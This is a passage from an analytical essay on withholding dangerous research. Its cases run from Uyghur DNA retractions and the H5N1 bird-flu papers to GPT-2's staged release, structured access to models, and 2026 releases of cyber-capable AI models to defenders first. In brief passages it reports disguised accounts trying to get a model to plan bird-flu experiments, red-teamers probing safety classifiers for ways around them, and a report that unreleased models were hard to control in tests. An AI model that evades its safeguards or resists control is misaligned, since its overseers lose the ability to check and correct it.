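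Since 2019, the Belgian scientist Yves Moreau has pressed journals to investigate research of this kind. Before that, he helped draw attention to a Kuwaiti law, later repealed, that required DNA profiling of the whole population. He told the South China Morning Post that researchers do not realise how much of their work contributes to dangerous surveillance technology around the world. He also said he focuses on China because he sees the biggest problems there.

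The best-documented retractions in his campaign involve DNA, not faces. In 2020 the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* retracted a study of Uyghur, Kazakh and Hui genetic markers for ethics violations. Three of its authors worked for a police bureau in Xinjiang that was under US sanctions, according to Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020). Springer Nature was then investigating more than two dozen other articles. In December 2021 its journal *Human Genetics* retracted a study of genetic variation among China's ethnic groups because the editors doubted that the donors had given informed consent. Three of the authors, including the two lead authors, agreed to the retraction (The Intercept, 2021). In 2023 Elsevier retracted a paper based on blood and saliva from Uyghurs and Kazakhs, and Wiley later retracted papers too, according to an account on an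 Ohio State University site.

Critics could ask journals to check for consent. An editor can request a consent form or a committee's approval, whereas few journals have a rule against helping a police state. But a signed form is weak evidence of consent when the people who signed it live under repression. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, notes that some donors may have signed under duress, and that state security agents are among the papers' authors. Perhaps no paperwork can establish consent in such a population.

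Consent also protects only the people in the data. Researchers could pay Uyghur volunteers living abroad for their photographs, satisfy every ethics committee and train the same classifier. It could then be used with cameras in Xinjiang to scan people who had never consented. Critics can therefore object to a particular dataset on grounds of consent, but they need the argument about harm to object to the study itself.

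### What researchers in the field think

In 2020 *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers who worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them in Europe or North America. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* gives the survey's main figures.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Biometric research on vulnerable populations is acceptable with consent | About 25% |
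| Such research is or may be unethical | 71% |
| Nobody should study sensitive characteristics such as sexual identity or ethnicity in this way | About 15% |
| Studies of sensitive characteristics should require informed consent | Over 40% |
| Researchers need specific consent from people whose images they use | 40% (193 people) |
| Research should depend on approval from an ethics board | Just under 50% |

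Most respondents were uneasy about studying vulnerable groups, but only about one in seven thought research on sensitive characteristics should not happen at all. Far more wanted conditions on how it is done. More than 40% also wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition, which means that many would ban this use of the technology but not the research. The survey is a rough guide to opinion in the field, because researchers who care about ethics may have been more likely to respond.

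### Who would test the tools

The main reply to the critics is that companies and governments will make claims about faces whether or not universities study the subject. If researchers who sympathise with the people at risk avoid it, nobody independent will check those claims. The hiring company HireVue, for instance, analysed job applicants' faces until it announced in January 2021 that it would stop. It went on analysing their intonation and behaviour, and an applicant cannot test whether such scores predict anything.

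To discredit the 97% figure, Bowyer and colleagues had to train a program that labelled people criminals from their photographs. A rule against building such a classifier would have forbidden both their experiment and the one it refuted. They also describe fairer tests for anyone still unconvinced. Researchers could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph, and keep the test pictures hidden from those who train the model.

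Stark and Hutson distrust this approach because, they argue, making regulators disprove each product separately gives developers power and makes physiognomy look like an open scientific question. They object to procedural safeguards on similar grounds, saying that requiring a human to review the software's verdicts is like giving a supervisor to a phrenologist with calipers. This is a good argument for banning sales without waiting for every product to fail a test. It is less persuasive against research, because they also say that critics have "debunked" claims to read sexual orientation and politics from faces, and debunking such a claim requires examining the evidence for it.

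Building another classifier at a university reveals little about whether Hikvision's camera works or how the police use it. To learn that, researchers need access to the product itself, which sellers and governments have little reason to grant. The criminality studies did not check anyone's claims either. Wu and Zhang set out to test physiognomy and concluded that it was valid, and Hashemi and Hall did much the same. The claims had already spread by the time other researchers showed why the evidence could not support them.

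## The case for withholding details: the gain-of-function record

Researchers with a dangerous finding can publish the claim and withhold the details that would let someone act on it. Biologists have argued about this compromise for years, mostly over gain-of-function experiments, which give a biological agent new or enhanced properties (in this debate, usually dangerous ones). In 2011 the United States government asked two journals to try this compromise. The attempt failed within months, and American policy has since moved from controlling papers to controlling which experiments receive federal money.

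### Why keep the details back

The argument rests on expected harm. Let p be the amount by which printing the methods raises the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm the catastrophe would do, and B the extra good that a full paper does compared with one that leaves the methods out. Withholding is the better choice when

p × H > B

Suppose an engineered virus would kill ten million people, and publishing the methods raises the probability of its release by one in 100,000. That adds 100 expected deaths, so publishing the methods must save more than 100 lives beyond those saved by publishing the claim alone. When the harm (H) is this large, even a very small increase in its probability (p) can be reason enough to withhold the methods.

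These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the methods also raised the chance of stopping a natural pandemic of the same size by one in 100,000, they would save 100 lives on average, enough to offset the expected harm. Supporters of withholding therefore need some reason to expect more harm than help.

Advocates of withholding details usually point out that a respiratory virus can cross the world in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. They also stress that publication is irreversible. "You can't unring a bell," the public-health researcher Michael Osterholm said several times during the 2011 dispute. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who advised the government in the same dispute, later argued for "slowing down access to dangerous information temporarily", according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life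 Sciences* (2017). A delay helps if defenders use the time. In Bostrom's terms, someone who redacts a paper accepts the idea hazard to contain the data hazard.

The argument is stronger for the cryptographic methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding than for deanonymization, because broken encryption could harm almost everyone, while deanonymization harms people one at a time.

### The bird flu papers

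H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has devastated poultry since 1997 and sometimes kills people who catch it from birds. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, asked a panel of experts what it should study. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts that the panel called for experiments on how the virus might start spreading from person to person. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, said the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

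NIH then funded Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

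On 12 October 2011, eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) began to receive copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The board grew out of advice on dual-use research that Congress had requested after someone mailed anthrax spores to public figures in 2001. In 2005 it had recommended full publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Paul Keim, its acting chair, now wished it had taken longer over that decision.

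On 21 November the board advised the journals to print the conclusions of the bird flu papers and to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended a restriction before. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, at first worried that restriction would be a slippery slope, but he came to think others could repeat the work too easily, and he did not want to "put a recipe out there". The Department of Health and Human Services made the advice public on 20 December. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back while the debate continued.

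In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. They later extended it, and it lasted a year. The moratorium reduced the risk of a laboratory accident but did not affect what the two finished papers would reveal.

The World Health Organization held a closed meeting in Geneva in mid-February. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild and prepare vaccines. They also corrected a misunderstanding by explaining that the new viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets. The attendees, mostly academic flu researchers, recommended publishing both papers in full. NIH then asked its board to reconsider.

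The board met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority and minority disagreed partly about facts. The majority thought Fouchier's virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so nobody could soon misuse the paper. They also thought that knowing which genetic changes mattered might improve surveillance. The minority thought the virus looked as harmful as the natural strain it came from, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that wild viruses would evolve along the same path as laboratory ones, and feared that officials who watched for the laboratory changes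 would miss others. They added that surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

NIH director Francis Collins agreed to full publication the following month. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), he wrote that the information had "clear value" for public health and "must be shared" with those who could use it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

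Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export that required a licence. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus went to court to establish that scientists don't need such a licence. It lost in 2013, and in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether they do.

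### Why redaction failed

By the March meeting, officials had effectively ruled out redaction, so the board never voted on whether full publication was better. Collins told the members that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system for selective release quickly. The board could only recommend publishing everything or nothing. Keim said that even the 12 members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy about the virus's danger, and he and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access.

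Selective release requires someone to run it. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, later listed the practical questions for a committee of the National Academies: who would hold the data, who would decide which people could see it, and how a university or public health laboratory could keep it confidential. Nobody had answers ready in 2012, but the organisers of a protein-design study released in tiers in 2025 had worked out some.

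American export law made the problem worse. It exempts basic research that scientists share openly, but researchers who agree to restrict who sees their results can lose the exemption. An author who agreed to withhold the methods for safety might therefore need a licence to send them to a foreign health ministry.

The countries with the most H5N1 outbreaks had a strong claim to see the details, and flu researchers elsewhere relied on them for virus samples. In 2011, after years of argument, WHO's member states had agreed on a framework for sharing samples and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where farmers had lost their flocks, saw redaction as a decision to keep information from them. If those countries had stopped sharing samples in response, flu surveillance would have suffered.

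A list of approved readers has another drawback, which the virologist Vincent Racaniello raised before the board's advice became public. Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, quotes him arguing that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments. Those scientists are the least likely to be on such a list.

It is also unclear how much secrecy would have achieved. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier said that his team and Kawaoka's had separately found some of the same genetic changes, which he called a shock to both of them. Casadevall saw the ease of repeating the work as a reason to withhold it. But if a skilled team could reach the result alone, withholding the details would mainly stop people who could follow the method but not devise it. The board had little evidence about whether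 such people could do the experiment at all.

Some members distrusted the process as well as the result. Osterholm wrote to Amy Patterson, an NIH official, in April that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that Osterholm complained that researchers with a stake in the decision had dominated, while nobody who worked on the front line of flu surveillance had spoken. He also warned that Fouchier had mentioned another result that would raise the same problem again. Patterson disagreed with his complaints.

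There is no public record of anyone using either paper to do harm. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because supporters of withholding were worried about a small chance of an enormous disaster, which would probably not have happened even if they were right about the risk.

The predicted benefit has been real but limited. Researchers who track H5N1 check samples for changes that might help the virus infect people, but they have learned which changes matter from many studies besides these two. One variant circulated in North American wild birds for about three months before anyone identified it in September 2024, according to Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter. Knowing what to look for helps less when samples arrive late, as the minority had warned.

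After the dispute, *Nature*'s editors decided not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. They had six papers assessed for dual-use risk in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none on those grounds.

### Botulinum, horsepox and a drug-discovery model

In 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. The team thought no existing antitoxin worked against it, so they decided to withhold the genetic sequence until one did. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual requirement that authors deposit sequences in a public database.

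This was a much easier case for withholding than H5N1, because only one laboratory held the information and the team had named a condition for releasing it. But other scientists could not readily check the claim that justified the secrecy. Government scientists eventually studied the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence was public by 2015. The alarm had been largely mistaken, and withholding the sequence had probably made the mistake harder to discover.

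The horsepox case shows that a single refusal achieves little. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Critics said the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Evans replied that the risk had always existed and that the world had to accept that such work was possible.

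*Science* and *Nature Communications* declined the paper. *PLOS ONE*, which has its own committee for dual-use research, reviewed it and published it in January 2018. The result had been in the news for months by then, so the later decision was mostly about whether to publish the methods. Authors can keep submitting a paper until some journal accepts it, or post it online themselves. Journals can reliably withhold details only if nearly all of them agree to, and the National Academies found in 2017 that journals had no shared policy.

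In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had made a commercial drug-discovery model favour toxic molecules, as an exercise for a Swiss conference on the misuse of science. Their company normally used the model to suggest molecules that would treat disease without poisoning the patient. In under six hours, the altered model produced about 40,000 molecules that it scored as sufficiently toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, which the team had not supplied as examples, and many were new.

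Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, so their figure is a count of predictions, and some of the new molecules may be harmless or impossible to make. They published the finding and a general account of the experiment but withheld the specifics, including the list of molecules. The biosecurity board had wanted something similar for H5N1. Withholding details was easier for Urbina and colleagues because they chose to do it themselves and health officials did not need the list.

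Withholding the list kept specific candidates from a would-be poisoner. It did less to stop a chemist who already ran such a model, because much of the method is the idea of reversing the model's purpose, which was published. That chemist would still have to obtain ingredients and make the substance without being caught, which may be harder than designing it. Urbina and colleagues wanted people in their industry to notice the risk, and a general description was enough for that audience.

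### From papers to funding

By the time someone submits a dangerous paper, the work exists and several people know about it. The National Academies concluded that officials do better to intervene before or during the research than at publication. The government also has more power before publication. The First Amendment's protection of free speech strongly limits the US government's ability to stop scientists from publishing work it did not fund. It has more leeway over work it funded, but that leeway is still limited. Under a presidential directive from the 1980s, only classification can restrict the reporting of federally funded research, unless a statute provides otherwise.

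In 2014 several federal laboratories had accidents, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. These accidents gave officials another reason to look at the experiments themselves, since redacting a paper does not prevent a virus from escaping during the research.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies must review the risks of work they fund on 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
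| February 2013 | The health department adds a special review before funding certain H5N1 experiments |
| October 2014 | The White House pauses new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | NIH lifts the pause; the health department reviews proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | A single policy covers dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, and more studies need special review |
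| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a replacement policy |
| July 2026 | The replacement prohibits federal funding for such research |

The lists in the early policies covered some harmless studies and missed some worrying ones. Imperiale asked the National Academies committee what officials would do about technologies nobody had thought of yet. He and the microbiologist David Relman also pointed to a 2005 paper that modelled a botulinum attack on the milk supply. It involved no laboratory work, so rules about handling pathogens did not apply to it.

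The 2024 policy followed the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. It was still narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Other supporters wanted Congress to extend it to privately funded work, and they also wanted rules for computational tools such as AI. Trump ordered the policy's replacement the day before it was due to take effect.

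### The July 2026 policy

The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens and defines the banned research by its likely results. Work counts as "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it spread or recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review any work that might meet this definition before the work can receive federal money.

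The policy leaves most decisions about publication to scientists and journals. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits their funder imposed on information, and the status of their institution's review if a journal asks them to flag such work. Journals "should consider" setting up special review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. There is no general requirement for a government official to approve a paper. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, states that the policy "is not intended to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish" research.

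Funding agreements can nevertheless restrict what researchers share. A project that passes review must follow a plan for reducing its risks, which can include controls on sharing information and a duty to warn journals before submitting a manuscript. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" can include an information hazard, so officials may consider what others could learn from a result when they decide whether to fund an experiment. An information hazard is not enough by itself, because the work must also risk one of the seven outcomes.

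The policy largely exempts purely computational research. It does not prohibit building models and software, or even using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. An experiment like Urbina's would fall outside the ban anyway, because ordinary chemicals are not biological agents.

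The exemption makes sense if building an agent is much harder than designing one. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined others in asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would add a check between designing an organism and making it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that they warned AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. Anthropic later disclosed that people using disguised accounts had tried to get its models to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Some security experts were alarmed, while the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology. If models become good at reconstructing missing methods, redacting a paper won't delay misuse for as long.

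Scientists have objected mainly to the policy's breadth and vagueness. Lipsitch said that its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to put "a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. Both comments appear in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and said the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

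The penalties make the vagueness matter more, because scientists who fail to recognise and report that their work has unexpectedly met the definition can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Cautious researchers may therefore avoid work near the boundary. According to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), NIH and other funders paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

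According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), those projects were to stay on hold until NIH had its own rules and the new review body was in place. Even the deadline for agencies to issue guidance is unclear, since the policy gives 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

A funding ban also sacrifices the warning that redaction is meant to preserve. Under the board's original advice in 2011, the public would still have learned that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. NIH almost certainly could not fund the same experiments today, so it would obtain neither the methods nor the warning. Researchers with other sources of money could still do such work, as Evans's team did with backing from a drug company. American officials have said they will look for ways to control privately funded research too, but they would need new legal powers to stop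 it, and they have no direct authority over foreign laboratories that take no American money.

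## The case for staged release

Staged release is meant to provide the middle option that the biosecurity board lacked in 2012. A developer uses what happens after each step to decide on the next.

Staging can help in two ways. An early step may reveal that the next one is too dangerous, so the developer can stop. Even if it reveals nothing, defenders gain time to prepare. Let q be the chance that full release would cause serious harm, and H the size of that harm. If full release would be harmful, let s be the chance that an earlier step reveals this in time, and R the harm that defenders can prevent with the extra time if nobody stops the release. D is what the delay costs legitimate users. Staging is worthwhile when

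q × (s × H + (1 − s) × R) > D

Suppose a publication has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Staged release gives a 30% chance of detecting the danger early enough to prevent all of that harm, and otherwise gives defenders time to prevent 20 units of it. On average, staging then prevents 4.4 units of harm. If the early stages cannot reveal the danger, that falls to 2 units, all of which depends on defenders using the time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) suggests using the intervals between stages to watch for malicious users and study potential harms, but warns that serious research on social effects can take months or even years.

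### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue an opening coherently for a page or more, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, automate abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

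| Date in 2019 | Size of model released | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; selected partners received access to the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

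Parameters are a model's weights. OpenAI's early announcements gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller sizes.

OpenAI had not announced this schedule in February. It called its decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. MIT Technology Review reports that the company moved to staged release in May. By then OpenAI believed that many other groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter one, which weakened the reason for holding it back.

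### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI arranged for four research organisations to study the larger GPT-2 models before releasing them to the public. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's news stories. A person picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might, and 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

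Kreps and McCain then automated the process and tested more of the output. Readers gave the three larger models average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that many readers noticed inaccuracies and explained them away.

OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the larger one. But the same scores suggest that most of the gain in credibility had come with the August release. OpenAI released that 774-million-parameter model even though it wrote in the announcement that the evidence on credibility made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". The measurements informed the discussion, but they don't appear to have stopped any release.

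The work on detection gave defenders useful tools, but not a solution. In May, OpenAI published a simple detector that looked at words and pairs of words. It distinguished human from machine text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. When OpenAI restricted the models to the 40 most likely next words, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. By November, a detector built on another language model reached about 95% accuracy on text from the full GPT-2.

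OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Such high accuracy was needed because people wrote most forum posts in 2019, whereas OpenAI's tests used equal numbers of human and machine passages. If 1% of posts were machine-written and the detector was wrong about 5% of each kind, only about 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. An adversary could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further on a particular kind of text. In one test with Amazon reviews, this lowered a detector's accuracy to 76%.

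OpenAI also watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no code or large-scale misuse, and the people involved seemed to lack the skill to do much. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI's warning may have been a small attention hazard.

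GPT-2 could have been misused, even though it was not. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned it on material from four extremist ideologies, and it produced consistent propaganda for those ideologies.

### What the episode could not show

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Crootof records that some accused the company of fear-mongering for attention, and that one suggestion was to rename it "ClosedAI". Wikipedia's article *GPT-2* quotes an open letter in which the online magazine *The Gradient* asked OpenAI to release the full model. The magazine compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that although people can use Photoshop to fake photographs, it has done limited damage because everyone knows about it.

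The Photoshop comparison is an argument for publishing as a warning, since it relies on public familiarity as the defence. OpenAI also wanted the public to become more sceptical of what it read, but thought people needed time. Photoshop's history doesn't show how much time they need, because editing a photograph takes a person some effort, whereas a text generator can write thousands of messages unattended.

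The fact that OpenAI found little misuse over the nine months cannot settle the dispute either. It would have found little if GPT-2 was harmless, if staging had worked, or if skilled groups had used the model where OpenAI could not see them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups were hard to monitor and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. To separate these explanations, researchers would have needed to observe and compare misuse of GPT-2 and of a similar model released all at once.

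The GPT-2 release also did not test a developer's ability to stop a staged release partway. Outsiders had replicated the model before the final stage, so withholding it at that point would have protected little. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan, even after others published larger models, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### Structured access

Each step of the GPT-2 release was irreversible, because anyone who had downloaded a model could keep it, alter it and pass it on. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) calls this "selective disclosure" and considers it a poor way to control a technology. Model size was also an imprecise control, since the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news.

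Shevlane's alternative relies on a model being both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without a copy. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let users send it questions, while limiting what they can access. Withholding part of the information rarely achieves the same control. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive replies. Users could produce no text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the chatbot's full output.

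Structured access needs two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from copying the model or retraining it to remove its safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor requests, limit their number, block people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

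One of Shevlane's examples concerns an inference capability, face recognition. Google sold a service that recognized only a set of celebrities, and limited which customers could use it. A customer could find a film star in an archive of photographs but could not use the service to identify a stranger on the street.

Releasing a model to wider and wider groups produces different evidence from releasing it in stages over time. When OpenAI published a small GPT-2, anyone could misuse it, so OpenAI could learn what malicious people would do. A developer that gives its strongest model to trusted defenders learns what the model can find or fix, but much less about how criminals would use it. Releasing to groups also depends on nobody passing the model on. OpenAI gave some GPT-2 partners a copy under a legal agreement and others only a secure interface. The image generator Stable Diffusion began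 with hosted access in 2022, but its weights leaked 12 days later.

Many university laboratories cannot afford to run a secure service, so Shevlane proposes a shared host for models from many developers. Even a shared host would not prevent the deanonymization attack, which requires only commercial language models.

### Protein design and DNA orders

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues applied structured access to the contents of their paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. The paper found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them.

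The work began in late 2023, when researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, explains in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that the researchers borrowed from coordinated disclosure in computer security. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the improved screening. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the researchers sent test sequences to four developers of screening software. The developers' programs at first failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, but each updated version missed only a few percent.

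To decide what to publish, the researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could check and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The resulting system answered the questions that Philip Campbell of *Nature* had raised after the H5N1 dispute. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

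The researchers also planned for the long term. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the system. Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

This case suited staged release better than H5N1 did, because the researchers could identify the defenders and give them software to install. But a company that does not screen its orders gains nothing from better screening software, and in June 2026 Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most DNA screening as voluntary and uneven. The access system also only partly answers the virologist Vincent Racaniello's objection, since an unknown scientist with a fresh idea may have more trouble convincing a committee than a professor would.

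### Mythos and the defenders-first releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing*, which gave defenders a head start by giving them access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview. This general-purpose model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to large firms such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available.

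By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, the head start could end as early as December 2026.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it said its safeguards were ready and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic set these systems to be overcautious, and they affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

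Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, and outsiders tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Still, the change within a week shows how much the timing of a step can depend on the developer's own judgement. OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber abilities to vetted researchers and government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

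Later in June the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. On 27 June, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations were getting Mythos back, and Anthropic later restored Fable 5 too. Nobody could have recalled GPT-2's weights this way. But the order cut off defenders along with everyone else, so an organisation that relies on structured access can suddenly lose its tools.

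Anthropic widened access again in the autumn, when its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers that security teams can apply for. Its general models continued to block most cybersecurity work. The next month it released Mythos 5.2, which organisations can access through verification programmes for cybersecurity or the life sciences, according to the software directory TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) extended access to vetted government security teams through a cloud service for the American public sector.

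Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws. That is better evidence of a useful delay than anything from GPT-2, because the partners had specific work to do and did much of it. But the flaws still have to be fixed, and in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Security experts cited by Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, also regard repair as the bottleneck. If repairs take longer than rivals need to build similar models, attackers will be able to find many of the same flaws before they are fixed.

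### Models that may never leave the laboratory

Developers sometimes halt a release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when a new model fell short in safety tests. Several academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, although Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they will behave in groups. A successful small trial could therefore give false reassurance about a wide release.

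Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that further testing will be enough for a safe release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

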